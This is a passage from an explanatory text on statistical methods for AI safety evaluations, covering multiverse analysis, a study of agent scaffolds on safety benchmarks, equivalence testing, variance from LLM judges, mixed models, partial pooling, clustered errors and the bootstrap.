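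She can adjust the other two p-values in the same way. The p-value for all eight families rises from 0.055 to 0.078, and the p-value without A rises from 0.109 to 0.164. The first increase reflects her freedom to choose among analyses. An evaluator who had planned only the analysis of all eight families could have reported 0.055.

The formal version of this method is post-selection inference in multiverse analysis (PIMA). It works with regression models, where the analyst may want to vary the control variables or the type of model as well as the data. Each observation's contribution to the estimated effect is roughly the part of the outcome that the control variables don't explain, multiplied by the part of the treatment variable that they don't explain. If the treatment has no effect, these contributions average zero, and the analyst can flip their signs at random to see how large an effect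 chance alone would produce.

Each observation contributes differently to each specification. PIMA flips the sign of an observation's contributions in all specifications at once, which preserves the overlap between the specifications, just as the shared patterns did above. The analyst gets an adjusted p-value for every specification, so she can look at all the results, pick the one she likes best and report its adjusted p-value. In large samples, the chance that she declares even one specification significant by mistake stays at about 5%. The joint test on the median tests only the curve as a whole, so it doesn't identify which specifications show an effect.

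### A multiverse of agent scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, combined a preregistered test with two specification curves. The subject is scaffolds, which are programs that route a user's request through several calls to a language model. Evaluators usually measure safety by putting benchmark questions directly to the model, while many products put a scaffold around it. Gringras compared direct questioning with three scaffolds:

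- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy can revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

The study used 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and a third set tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look harmful. Putting every question to six models in all four conditions produced 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, including 2,000 from the sycophancy test that came from the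 wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

The main analysis was a logistic regression, which modeled the odds of a safe response from the scaffold, the model and the benchmark. Holm's procedure corrected for the three comparisons with direct questioning. Gringras computed the confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing whole questions with replacement, each with all its responses, and recomputing the result.

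| Scaffold | Change in safe responses, in points (95% interval) | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 0.017 |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 0.017 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | below 0.001 |

With direct questioning, 75.9% of responses were safe. Map-reduce lowered this to 68.6%, which adds about one unsafe response for every 14 questions. Grouping the responses by question had the same benefit as pairing items. For ReAct, an interval that treats all the responses as unrelated includes zero (−1.7 to +0.2).

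These averages combine very different effects on the four benchmarks. The changes, in points, were:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The first specification curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks (all four, all but sycophancy, all but XSTest and OR-Bench), three sets of models (all six, all but Opus 4.6, all but DeepSeek V3.2) and two ways of treating answers that the scoring software couldn't parse. The last choice can turn a single model's loss into a gain. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro loses 1.6 points under ReAct if unparseable answers count as unsafe, and gains 0.6 if they are left out.

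Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 specifications. For the other scaffolds, the number of significant results depended on how the standard errors were calculated. Gringras first computed the curve with ordinary standard errors, which ignore that the same questions appear in every condition. Correcting this made 13 of the 54 comparisons newly significant without changing any estimate. Eleven were losses of safety under ReAct or multi-agent, and two were gains under ReAct. The share of significant specifications is a poor measure of how robust a finding is, because it can change this much with the standard error.

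Gringras notes that counting significant specifications is not a test of the curve. The registered plan included 500 permutations, but the paper reports medians, ranges and counts without a joint test. A joint test would have been useful for two of the scaffolds, but its absence hardly matters for the third, map-reduce, where the loss is about 17 standard errors from zero.

### What 18 agreeing specifications missed

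Agreement across all 18 specifications shows that the map-reduce result doesn't depend on the choices that Gringras varied. Two other choices mattered much more.

The first was the set of benchmarks. All 18 specifications include both TruthfulQA and BBQ, the two on which map-reduce did badly. The results by benchmark imply that leaving out TruthfulQA alone would have reduced the average loss from 7.3 points to less than 2. An evaluator could reasonably object to leaving it out, but the curve doesn't show how heavily the size of the loss depends on this one benchmark.

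The second was the design of the scaffold. Map-reduce sent each part of a question to a separate call, and those calls rarely included the multiple-choice options. In another experiment, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, Gringras added the options to every such call, with an instruction to consider them. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. Some of the recovery may have come from the instruction rather than the options. Still, much of the apparent loss of safety probably came from models answering multiple-choice questions without seeing the choices. No reanalysis of the original responses could have shown this, because the same fault affected all of them.

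### Significant but equivalent to no effect

The ReAct result is statistically significant but also practically zero by the study's own standard. These two conclusions come from tests with different null hypotheses.

An ordinary test can reject the hypothesis of no effect but can't confirm it, since a result may fail to reach significance just because the sample is small. In a smaller experiment within the same study, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of ten factual questions and found a difference of −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −16 to +15. The difference is not significant, but the interval is too wide to conclude that the format makes no difference.

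Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is negligible. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. She runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and declares the effect equivalent to zero only if both are significant. At the 0.05 level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% on its own side.

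Gringras set the margin at 2 points in either direction, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The 90% interval for ReAct runs from −1.19 to −0.30. It excludes zero, so the effect is significant, and it stays within 2 points, so the effect is also equivalent to zero under this margin. Both conclusions hold for multi-agent, whose interval runs from −1.37 to −0.28. A study with 60,112 responses can detect effects too small to matter in practice, and equivalence testing lets the researcher report that an effect is that small, rather than reporting only a significant harm.

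The verdict depends on the margin, so the researcher has to fix it before seeing the results. With a margin of 1 point, both scaffolds would have failed the equivalence test. A scaffold that is equivalent on average can also still change scores on individual benchmarks. The effect was equivalent to zero in only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark. ReAct lowered the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 5.2 points, and multi-agent lowered it on BBQ by 7.6. A company that deployed the multi-agent scaffold because its average effect was negligible could be badly misled about bias.

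### Beneficial in 74.2% of specifications, harmful on average

The second curve is exploratory. It varies nine choices across five models, giving 384 specifications. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improves safety in 285 of them (74.2%), but in the main analysis it significantly lowers safety, by 0.8 points.

Gringras reports this inconsistency as a reason not to rely on any single specification, but doesn't explain it. The results by benchmark suggest an explanation, though only by inference. Multi-agent did better on TruthfulQA and sycophancy and hardly changed the score on XSTest and OR-Bench, so its average loss comes almost entirely from BBQ. Weighting the four benchmarks by their numbers of responses reproduces the average of −0.8 points, and leaving out BBQ changes it to about +2.3. A specification that leaves out BBQ, or counts less of it, would therefore tend to show a benefit.

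One of the choices that Gringras listed in advance, using only BBQ's ambiguous questions, would have this effect. The passage doesn't reveal the answer to these questions, so "unknown" is correct, but it does reveal the answer to BBQ's other questions. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the others. Using only the ambiguous questions would turn the scaffold's largest loss into a small gain. By contrast, all 18 specifications in the first curve include BBQ, which would keep their estimates for multi-agent low.

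The change from six models to five is a less likely explanation. Multi-agent lowered the average for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9 points each, more than for any other model. Leaving out either one would raise the overall average to about −0.2, which is still not a benefit.

If this explanation is right, the 74.2% mostly reflects how many of the 384 specifications give BBQ little or no weight, so it shouldn't be read as support for the scaffold. A multi-agent critic seems to make models better at some things and worse at answering questions about people when the passage contains the answer, and no average over benchmarks can show both effects.

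### Departures from the registered plan

Gringras logs nine points on which the study differed from its registered plan or had to settle something the plan left open. In four cases, including the choice of tools for ReAct and the number of revisions after criticism, the latest version of the study follows the plan after all. The other five remain:

- **Statistical model:** the plan specified a mixed model, in which each question has its own random effect. The study used logistic regression with standard errors that allow for repeated questions.
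- **Specifications:** the plan called for between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications. The study ran 18 in the main curve and 384 in the exploratory one.
- **Models:** Gringras added Mistral Large 2 to the five planned models, before removing the blinding that hid which condition each response came from.
- **Length limit:** every condition had a limit of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words, per answer. The scaffolds should have had 2,048, but a configuration error halved this.
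- **Data:** the main analysis uses only the version of each question with a short context, which the plan had neither required nor ruled out.

The length limit is the most worrying, because it restricted only the scaffolds and could have made them look worse. The reduction in specifications is easier to understand, because crossing every option for the 29 analytic choices Gringras had registered would give more than 5 billion specifications. No study can run that many, so researchers have to select which to run, and their selection is a further analytic choice.

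The small effects also depend on which models the study includes. Without Opus 4.6, the corrected p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.16 for ReAct and to 0.086 for multi-agent. Both effects also become non-significant without GPT-5.2, whose temperature (the randomness of its answers) Gringras couldn't set. The map-reduce loss remains significant in both cases, at 5.6 points without Opus 4.6 and 7.4 without GPT-5.2.

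The choice of scorer for refusals had a bigger effect than any of these. The plan specified a language model as judge for XSTest and OR-Bench, but an earlier version of the study used a classifier that searched for typical refusal phrases. Across 11,622 responses, the two agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier tended to mislabel the long reasoning of scaffolded models as partial compliance. Gringras checked five findings and concluded that the classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of them.

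This example supports both fixing the analysis in advance and reporting the alternatives. The study went wrong when it departed from the registered judge and recovered when it returned to it, which favours a fixed plan. But the judge was right because it was the better scorer, and a plan could just as easily have specified the keyword classifier. Following that plan would have preserved an error that comparing the two scorers would have exposed. The main specification curve would not have exposed it, because the scorer was not among the three choices it varied.

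### What a reader should conclude from a multiverse

Hullman asks what readers would gain if every paper came with a multiverse. The question is practical because researchers can already have an AI agent rerun a paper's analysis with different choices. In a paper with Julia Rohrer and Andrew Gelman, she argues that the answer depends on what the multiverse is for.

Hullman finds reporting every defensible analysis most convincing as a tool for reflection and criticism. A critic who shows that a published result disappears under several reasonable analyses has made a point, even if the list is incomplete. The approach is less reliable for persuasion, because a sceptic can reject the list. Hullman sees no reason to expect that researchers who can't agree on one analysis will agree more easily on a whole set. Drawing inferences about an effect is harder still, because all the analyses then need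 the same estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis tries to estimate. Gringras's averages with and without BBQ estimate different quantities, so it makes little sense to ask which is closer to the truth.

Advocates of multiverse analysis can accept much of this. Short and colleagues list three goals: measuring how much the results vary, finding which choices cause the variation, and drawing conclusions about the effect. The objections about inference apply mainly to the third. A curve can show which choices matter even when nobody agrees on the correct specification, which may well be the most valuable thing for an AI evaluator to learn.

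One reader who replied to Hullman suggested that results from many teams might be too persuasive, because it is hard for an individual scientist to criticise a large group that presents many analyses. Another found the idea valuable but doubted it was practical, because a true multiverse would also have to include every way of designing the experiment and measuring the outcome, which is impossible. This reader would rather have researchers state the assumptions behind a single analysis more openly.

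That second concern fits Gringras's study well, because the missing answer options were a design problem that no analysis of the existing data could have fixed. Rerunning an AI evaluation with a different prompt or scaffold is fairly easy, but someone has to think of the right variation first. Gringras discovered that the options were missing by recording what each call to the model received, a step that no list of specifications had required.

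## The case for building analytic choices into the error bar

A specification curve shows how the estimate changes with the judge or the prompt, but it gives a separate standard error for each specification and no overall interval. In Zhang's experiment, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful varied by 24 points across 12 judge prompts, while the standard error under any one prompt was only about 2 points, so an interval based on a single prompt would have left out most of the uncertainty.

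An evaluator could have used a different judge prompt, just as she could have drawn different test items. Her error bar already accounts for random variation in the items. Supporters of the third view want it to account for the judge and the prompt too, because readers want to know how often the model gives harmful answers, and hardly anyone cares how it scores under one wording of the judge's instructions. With this wider interval, nobody has to interpret a count of significant specifications, and the evaluator can work out whether more items, judges or prompts would improve her precision most.

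### An idea from psychological testing

Psychologists had this problem long before language models. A pupil's mark on an essay depends on the pupil, the essay question and the grader. Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, set out in a 1972 book, to separate these sources of variation.

The method starts with a generalizability study, in which several graders mark the same work and the researcher estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. She then uses those estimates in a decision study to predict how precise the average would be with other numbers of graders and questions. This suits AI evaluation well because adding a model as a judge requires only some extra calls to it, while a human grader has to be recruited and trained.

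### Items, judges and their interaction

Suppose M judges each score the same N answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the evaluator averages all the scores. Each score is the sum of four parts:

- the overall average
- an item effect, which is high if the model did well on that item
- a judge effect, which is high if the judge is lenient
- an interaction, which is high if this judge is unusually lenient about this item (it also absorbs any leftover noise)

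If the effects are independent, their variances add up, and each one shrinks with the number of separate draws behind it:

Variance of the average = item variance/N + judge variance/M + interaction variance/(NM)

Take an item variance of 0.04, a judge variance of 0.001 and an interaction variance of 0.01. The judge variance looks negligible, since it means that judges' average scores typically differ from the overall average by only about 3 points. But with 400 items and one judge, the variance is

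0.04/400 + 0.001/1 + 0.01/400 = 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.000025 = 0.001125,

and the standard error is its square root, 0.034, or 3.4 points. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the judge.

The usual formula gives 1.1 points. It estimates the variance from the spread of the 400 scores and divides by 400. A lenient judge raises all 400 scores together, which leaves their spread unchanged, so the result doesn't reflect the leniency.

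| Design | Usual standard error | Standard error with judge variance |
|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one judge | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 4,000 items, one judge | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 400 items, three judges | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Going from 400 items to 4,000 barely reduces the standard error, because it can't fall below 3.2 points with only one judge. Having three judges score the original 400 items lowers it to 2.1 points and takes 1,200 verdicts instead of 4,000.

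The usual 95% interval also becomes less reliable as the data set grows, because it narrows around one judge's average score. If judges' leniency follows a normal distribution, the interval contains the true average about 49% of the time with 400 items and 17% of the time with 4,000.

### Total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends this calculation to the other parts of an evaluation. Its "total evaluation error" framework includes effects for items, prompt wordings, temperatures and models, as well as interactions between pairs of them and the noise that remains across repeats of the same call.

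One application is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that paid Messing's salary for this work. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four language models. The decomposition gives the following shares of the variance:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
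| Everything else | 6.3% |

Prompt wording by itself accounts for less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge accounts for 12.4%. A new wording that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient. Most of the responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about the few borderline ones.

These components can guide spending. Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions of every call would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

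In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The corrected errors were therefore about two to three times as large, as in the worked example above.

Messing then checked how often the intervals contain the right value, using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Three judges scored each match under five prompt wordings. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches only 78% of them contained the right value. At least 95% of the corrected intervals contained it.

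The "right value" in this simulation is the average over the same 15 combinations of judge and wording, so the result doesn't show that the judges were correct. Comparing their ratings with the human votes is more informative about that. When the judges rated answers on a five-point scale, averaging over the combinations raised agreement with individual voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they compared the two answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

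Averaging over judges and wordings also leaves a developer less noise to exploit. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score, that score will be about two standard deviations too high. Messing estimates the expected boost at 56 points on the Elo rating scale with one judge and one wording, and at 32 points with all 15 combinations of judge and wording. With as many matches as a model typically has at launch, the projected boost is 41 points with one combination and 7 with all 15. More matches reduce the sampling noise, but only averaging over judges and wordings reduces the noise from those choices.

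### When the headline is a difference

The judge's 43.8% share on AILuminate overstates the problem when comparing two models, because any leniency the judge shows to both cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement about the size of the gap between the models. That disagreement can still be large, as it was between Zhang's judge prompts.

Messing acknowledges that the framework doesn't capture interactions between the judge and the model being tested. This interaction is the most important term when comparing two models. An evaluator can estimate it by having several judges score both models, computing the gap between the models for each judge, and using the spread of those gaps instead of the spread of the judges' average scores.

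Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, includes a term for the interaction between model and harness, the program that supplies an agent's instructions and tools. The data cover 17 models and six harnesses. Some models do better with one harness and some with another, and the standard deviation of this interaction is 3.5 points. The leaderboard's own intervals count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and harness, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

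### Mixed models for questions and for leaderboards

All of these are mixed models, which combine fixed and random effects. An analyst treats an effect as fixed if she is interested in those particular models or judges, and as random if she regards them as a sample from a larger population.

Whether an effect should be fixed or random depends on the claim. For test questions, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance on all similar questions. The questions are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so the only uncertainty is that a model may answer the same question differently next time. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator also has to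 account for the choice of questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, an online overview of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. A mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions.

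The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one on reading simple tables and the other on judging logical arguments. They answered each table question fairly consistently but found some much harder than others. The logic questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models answered them less consistently. An evaluator would therefore gain more precision by adding new questions to the table set and by repeating runs on the logic set.

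*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a mixed model to compare several language models at once. Each language model has a fixed effect and each question a random one, which extends Miller's pairing of items to any number of models. Six small open models answered the same 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, giving 15 pairs to compare. Five pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. Under the mixed model, only two of those three remained significant, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034 and the corrected threshold was 0.0033.

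Mandujano Reyes still has to correct for 15 comparisons among six AI models because the model effects are fixed. Random effects for questions make the standard errors more accurate, but they don't stop the AI model with the luckiest score from looking better than it is. To correct for that luck within the statistical model, an analyst has to treat the effects she is comparing as draws from a common distribution.

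### Partial pooling

Suppose the evaluator of the eight invented families wants to know how large the gain is in family A. She could use A's own estimate of 9 points, or she could assume that all families gain equally and use the average of 3.25. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives more weight to a family's own estimate when it is precise:

Pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average

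w = between-family variance / (between-family variance + squared standard error)

She first has to estimate how much the true gains vary. The eight observed differences have a variance of 13.1. Subtracting the expected noise, estimated by the average squared standard error of 3.5, leaves a between-family variance of about 9.6. For family A, with a standard error of 2.70, the weight w is 9.6/(9.6 + 7.3) = 0.57, and the pooled estimate is 0.57 × 9 + 0.43 × 3.25, or about 6.5 points.

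| Evaluation family | Own estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6.5 |
| B | 6 | 5.1 |
| C | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 4 | 3.8 |
| E | 3 | 3.0 |
| F | 2 | 2.3 |
| G | −1 | −0.4 |
| H | −2 | −0.6 |

Family A moves the most because it has both the most extreme estimate and the largest standard error. The largest of several noisy estimates is usually too large, so an evaluator who put A's 9 points in her headline would probably get a smaller number if she repeated the test.

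Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that partial pooling often makes a separate correction unnecessary. The usual corrections leave the estimates unchanged and set a stricter threshold for significance, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, so fewer differences look significant. Pooling has this effect mostly when the groups barely differ, which is when false positives are the greatest risk.

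Simulations based on a test-coaching experiment in eight schools compared partial pooling with separate, uncorrected estimates. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, well below the standard errors of 9 to 18. Without pooling or correction, at least one of the 28 comparisons between schools was significant in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant comparisons had the right sign. With partial pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%. The conditions favoured partial pooling because the simulated effects came from a normal distribution, as the pooling model assumes.

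The invented families differ from one another by more than noise would explain, so pooling has less effect. Of the 28 comparisons between them, 11 are significant before pooling and 8 afterwards.

For comparisons with zero, pooling provides even less protection here. The same five families, A to E, have 95% intervals that exclude zero before and after pooling, whereas a Bonferroni correction for eight tests would leave only A and B. Pooling slightly strengthens the evidence of a gain in E, because it counts the other families' gains partly as evidence about E. This is reasonable if the families measure similar things, but much harder to defend if E tests for flattery and the others test for refusals of harmful requests.

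Gelman and colleagues recognise that pooling is limited by its assumption that the effects are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could have predicted beforehand which would be larger. They think this assumption is natural for one treatment at eight sites, but say that outcomes from very different domains need a more elaborate model. An evaluator who trained a model specifically to do better on family A had reason to expect a larger gain there, so she should not pull that gain towards the others as if the effects were exchangeable. Gelman and colleagues also accept that a classical correction can be reasonable when the true effects are known to be tiny.

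In *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, the ecologists Ogle and colleagues (2019) reject the broader claim that these models are immune to the multiple comparisons problem. They propose an index that helps analysts judge whether a model is likely to keep the chance of any false positive at the intended level.

### Partial pooling in AI evaluation

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) brings partial pooling to AI evaluation with a software package from the UK AI Security Institute. The package fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which pool information across levels such as items, benchmarks and domains. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and updates it with the data. The package is meant especially for expensive tests of AI agents, which may produce fewer than 20 results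 per evaluation.

Pooling effects in a model protects against false positives from multiple comparisons, but the protection is weak when there is little pooling. Luettgau and colleagues say that no correction is needed because a single model estimates all the effects at once. That explanation is incomplete, because a regression with a separate, unpooled effect for each family does the same and produces as many false positives as separate tests would.

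Their rule of declaring two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's is also risky. A model tested on very few items has a wide interval, which could easily contain the interval of a much better or worse model. An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance avoids this error.

A more general objection is that priors are analytic choices too, so they give the evaluator new ways to steer the result. Luettgau and colleagues concede this, but reply that priors are at least written down, where other researchers can criticise them. They also recommend checking in advance that the priors imply plausible scores.

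A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, offers some evidence that the approach helps with small samples. The approach's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort moved a quarter as much as those from a cluster bootstrap when the amount of data changed. However, pooling would make estimates more stable even if it pulled them towards the wrong value.

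### Too few judges to measure the spread

The calculation above treated the variance between judges as known. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it from the judges she has, and three judges provide very little information about how much judges differ in general.

Suppose three judges' average scores have an estimated standard deviation of 3.2 points, and judges' leniency is normally distributed. Even ignoring the noise from items, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 20 points. With nine judges, it would run from 2.1 to 6.1. The corrected standard error is therefore very uncertain, and the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is too narrow. For an average of three judges, with no other source of error, the interval would need 4.3 standard errors on each side.

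The usual formula in effect sets the judge variance to zero. A poor estimate of a large source of error is generally better than none, so the corrected interval is still preferable, but an evaluator with three judges shouldn't present it as exact. Messing's finding that terms involving judges account for most of the variance on AILuminate is more certain than their exact share, which is 73% with all three judges and 68% to 83% when any one of them is left out.

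### Nine judges, about two votes

The formula also assumes that judges err independently, which is why it divides the judge variance by M. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven developers. In the main experiment, the models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

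If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes that they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would almost never happen if they erred independently. Choosing one judge from each developer didn't help, and the results were similar on two other language tasks and on a test of preferences between answers.

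The same correlation would weaken the benefit of extra judges in the worked example. Three judges would be worth only 1.7 independent ones, and the standard error would be 2.7 points instead of 2.1. With nine judges, it would be 2.4 points instead of 1.5. This is only an illustration, because Kohli measured correlations between errors on individual items, while the largest term in the example concerns judges' overall leniency. Judges might also be more or less alike on long, open-ended answers, which Kohli didn't test.

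Kohli also found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task. On one task, it was 84.2% accurate, compared with 77.7% for the panel's majority vote. Messing's advice to average over judges still makes sense when an evaluator has no reliable labels to check them against, because she can't tell which judge is best and averaging at least protects her from picking the worst one.

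An error shared by all the judges is worse than a high correlation, because the variance components don't include it at all. If every judge overlooks the same kind of harmful answer, they agree, the estimated judge variance is small, and the interval is narrow around the wrong value. Messing acknowledges that the framework measures reliability and that only outside evidence, such as human labels, can show whether the judges are correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores.

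### Judges are picked, not drawn at random

Test items can plausibly stand for a larger pool of similar items. The pool that three judges stand for is harder to define when the evaluator chose them because they were well known, affordable and reasonably accurate. She wouldn't want to draw them at random from all possible judges, since most of those are bad.

Messing agrees and treats judge models and temperatures as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. He treats items and prompt wordings as random, provided all the wordings measure the same thing. He recommends either averaging over several judges or reporting the differences between them next to the estimate, as in a multiverse analysis.

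His intervals don't follow this distinction strictly. They include a term for differences between judges, which allows for generalizing to new ones. Messing acknowledges that this makes the intervals too wide for a claim about a fixed panel, where they contain the right value 99% to 100% of the time. For such a claim, he recommends holding the judges and wordings fixed and resampling only the matches. But for a claim about new judges, the term is probably too small, because it divides the squared differences between judges by M, as if the panel were the whole population. The usual estimate for a wider population divides by M − 1, which gives a figure 50% larger when there are three judges.

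Whether to treat the judges as fixed or random therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. In the worked example, with 400 items and three judges, the standard error is 1.0 points if her headline is about the average verdict of these three judges, and 2.1 points if it is about judges like them. She can defend the smaller figure if she names the judges in the headline and shows how far their verdicts differ. If she writes only that the model has become safer, most readers will assume that another competent judge would have agreed, so the larger figure applies.

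## What to resample: items, evaluation families or models

Evaluation families, like judges, count as fixed or random depending on the claim. An evaluator who reports an average gain of 3.25 points over eight families may mean only that the modified model does better on those eight. The families are then fixed, and only the items in each family could have differed by chance. She may instead mean that the model does better on behaviours of this kind, with the eight families as examples. In that case the families are random, because she could have chosen eight others and found a larger or smaller gain.

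The resampling unit is whatever an evaluator redraws or relabels as a whole to estimate how much the result could have varied. Under a fixed plan, she names one unit beforehand, which was the family in the sign-flip test above. In a multiverse analysis, she often keeps the item as the unit and treats leaving out a family as one more specification. If she builds her choices into the error bar, she adds a variance component for families. On the invented data, the two-sided p-value is 0.055 when she flips the signs of whole families, but about one in a million when only the items vary.

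### Items that come in groups

The usual standard error assumes that the evaluator drew the items independently. Miller points out that many benchmarks break this assumption, for instance by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. He recommends clustered standard errors, which take three steps to compute:

1. Subtract the average score from each item's score.
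2. Add up the results within each group of related items.
3. Square the group totals, add them together, take the square root and divide by the number of items.

If the items in a group are unrelated, positive and negative values tend to cancel within the group, and the result is close to the usual standard error. If a model always gets all the items in a group right or all of them wrong, each group counts as a single observation. To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same steps to the item-by-item differences in their scores, which keeps the benefit of pairing.

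Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

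For groups of equal size, a simple formula links the two. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. The MGSM figures imply a ρ of about 0.28.

Even a modest correlation between items can change a conclusion. In the example at the start, a gain of 4 points on 400 items had a standard error of 2.0 and an interval from 0.1 to 7.9. Suppose the 400 items are 80 passages with five questions each, and the differences within a passage have a correlation ρ of 0.2. The design effect is then 1.8, the standard error rises to 2.7, and the interval now includes zero, running from −1.2 to 9.2.

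### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. For the gain of 4 points, it works like this:

1. List the difference between the two models on every item. Here 40 differences are +1, 24 are −1 and 336 are 0.
2. Draw 400 differences at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some items come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
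3. Average the 400 differences drawn.
4. Repeat the draw and the average 10,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages is the bootstrap standard error, here about 2.0 points. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the averages and is close to the interval from the formula. Doubling the share of averages at or below zero gives a rough two-sided p-value.

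This is called the paired bootstrap because each draw includes both models' scores on the same item. Redrawing each model's scores separately would give the larger standard error of 2.9 points. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, since the formula gives the same answer with less work. Bootstrapping is more useful for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a median or a model's rank.

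The resampling unit is also easy to change. In a cluster bootstrap, the analyst resamples whole groups, as in Gringras's study of scaffolds. In a hierarchical bootstrap, the analyst resamples families, then resamples the items within each family drawn. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses this method for its estimates of how long a task agents can complete.

### Two answers from the same eight families

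If only the items vary, the evaluator can calculate the standard error of the average gain from just the eight standard errors in the invented data. Their squares add up to 28.1. The square root of that sum is 5.30, and dividing it by eight gives a standard error of 0.66 points. The average gain of 3.25 points is 4.9 standard errors from zero.

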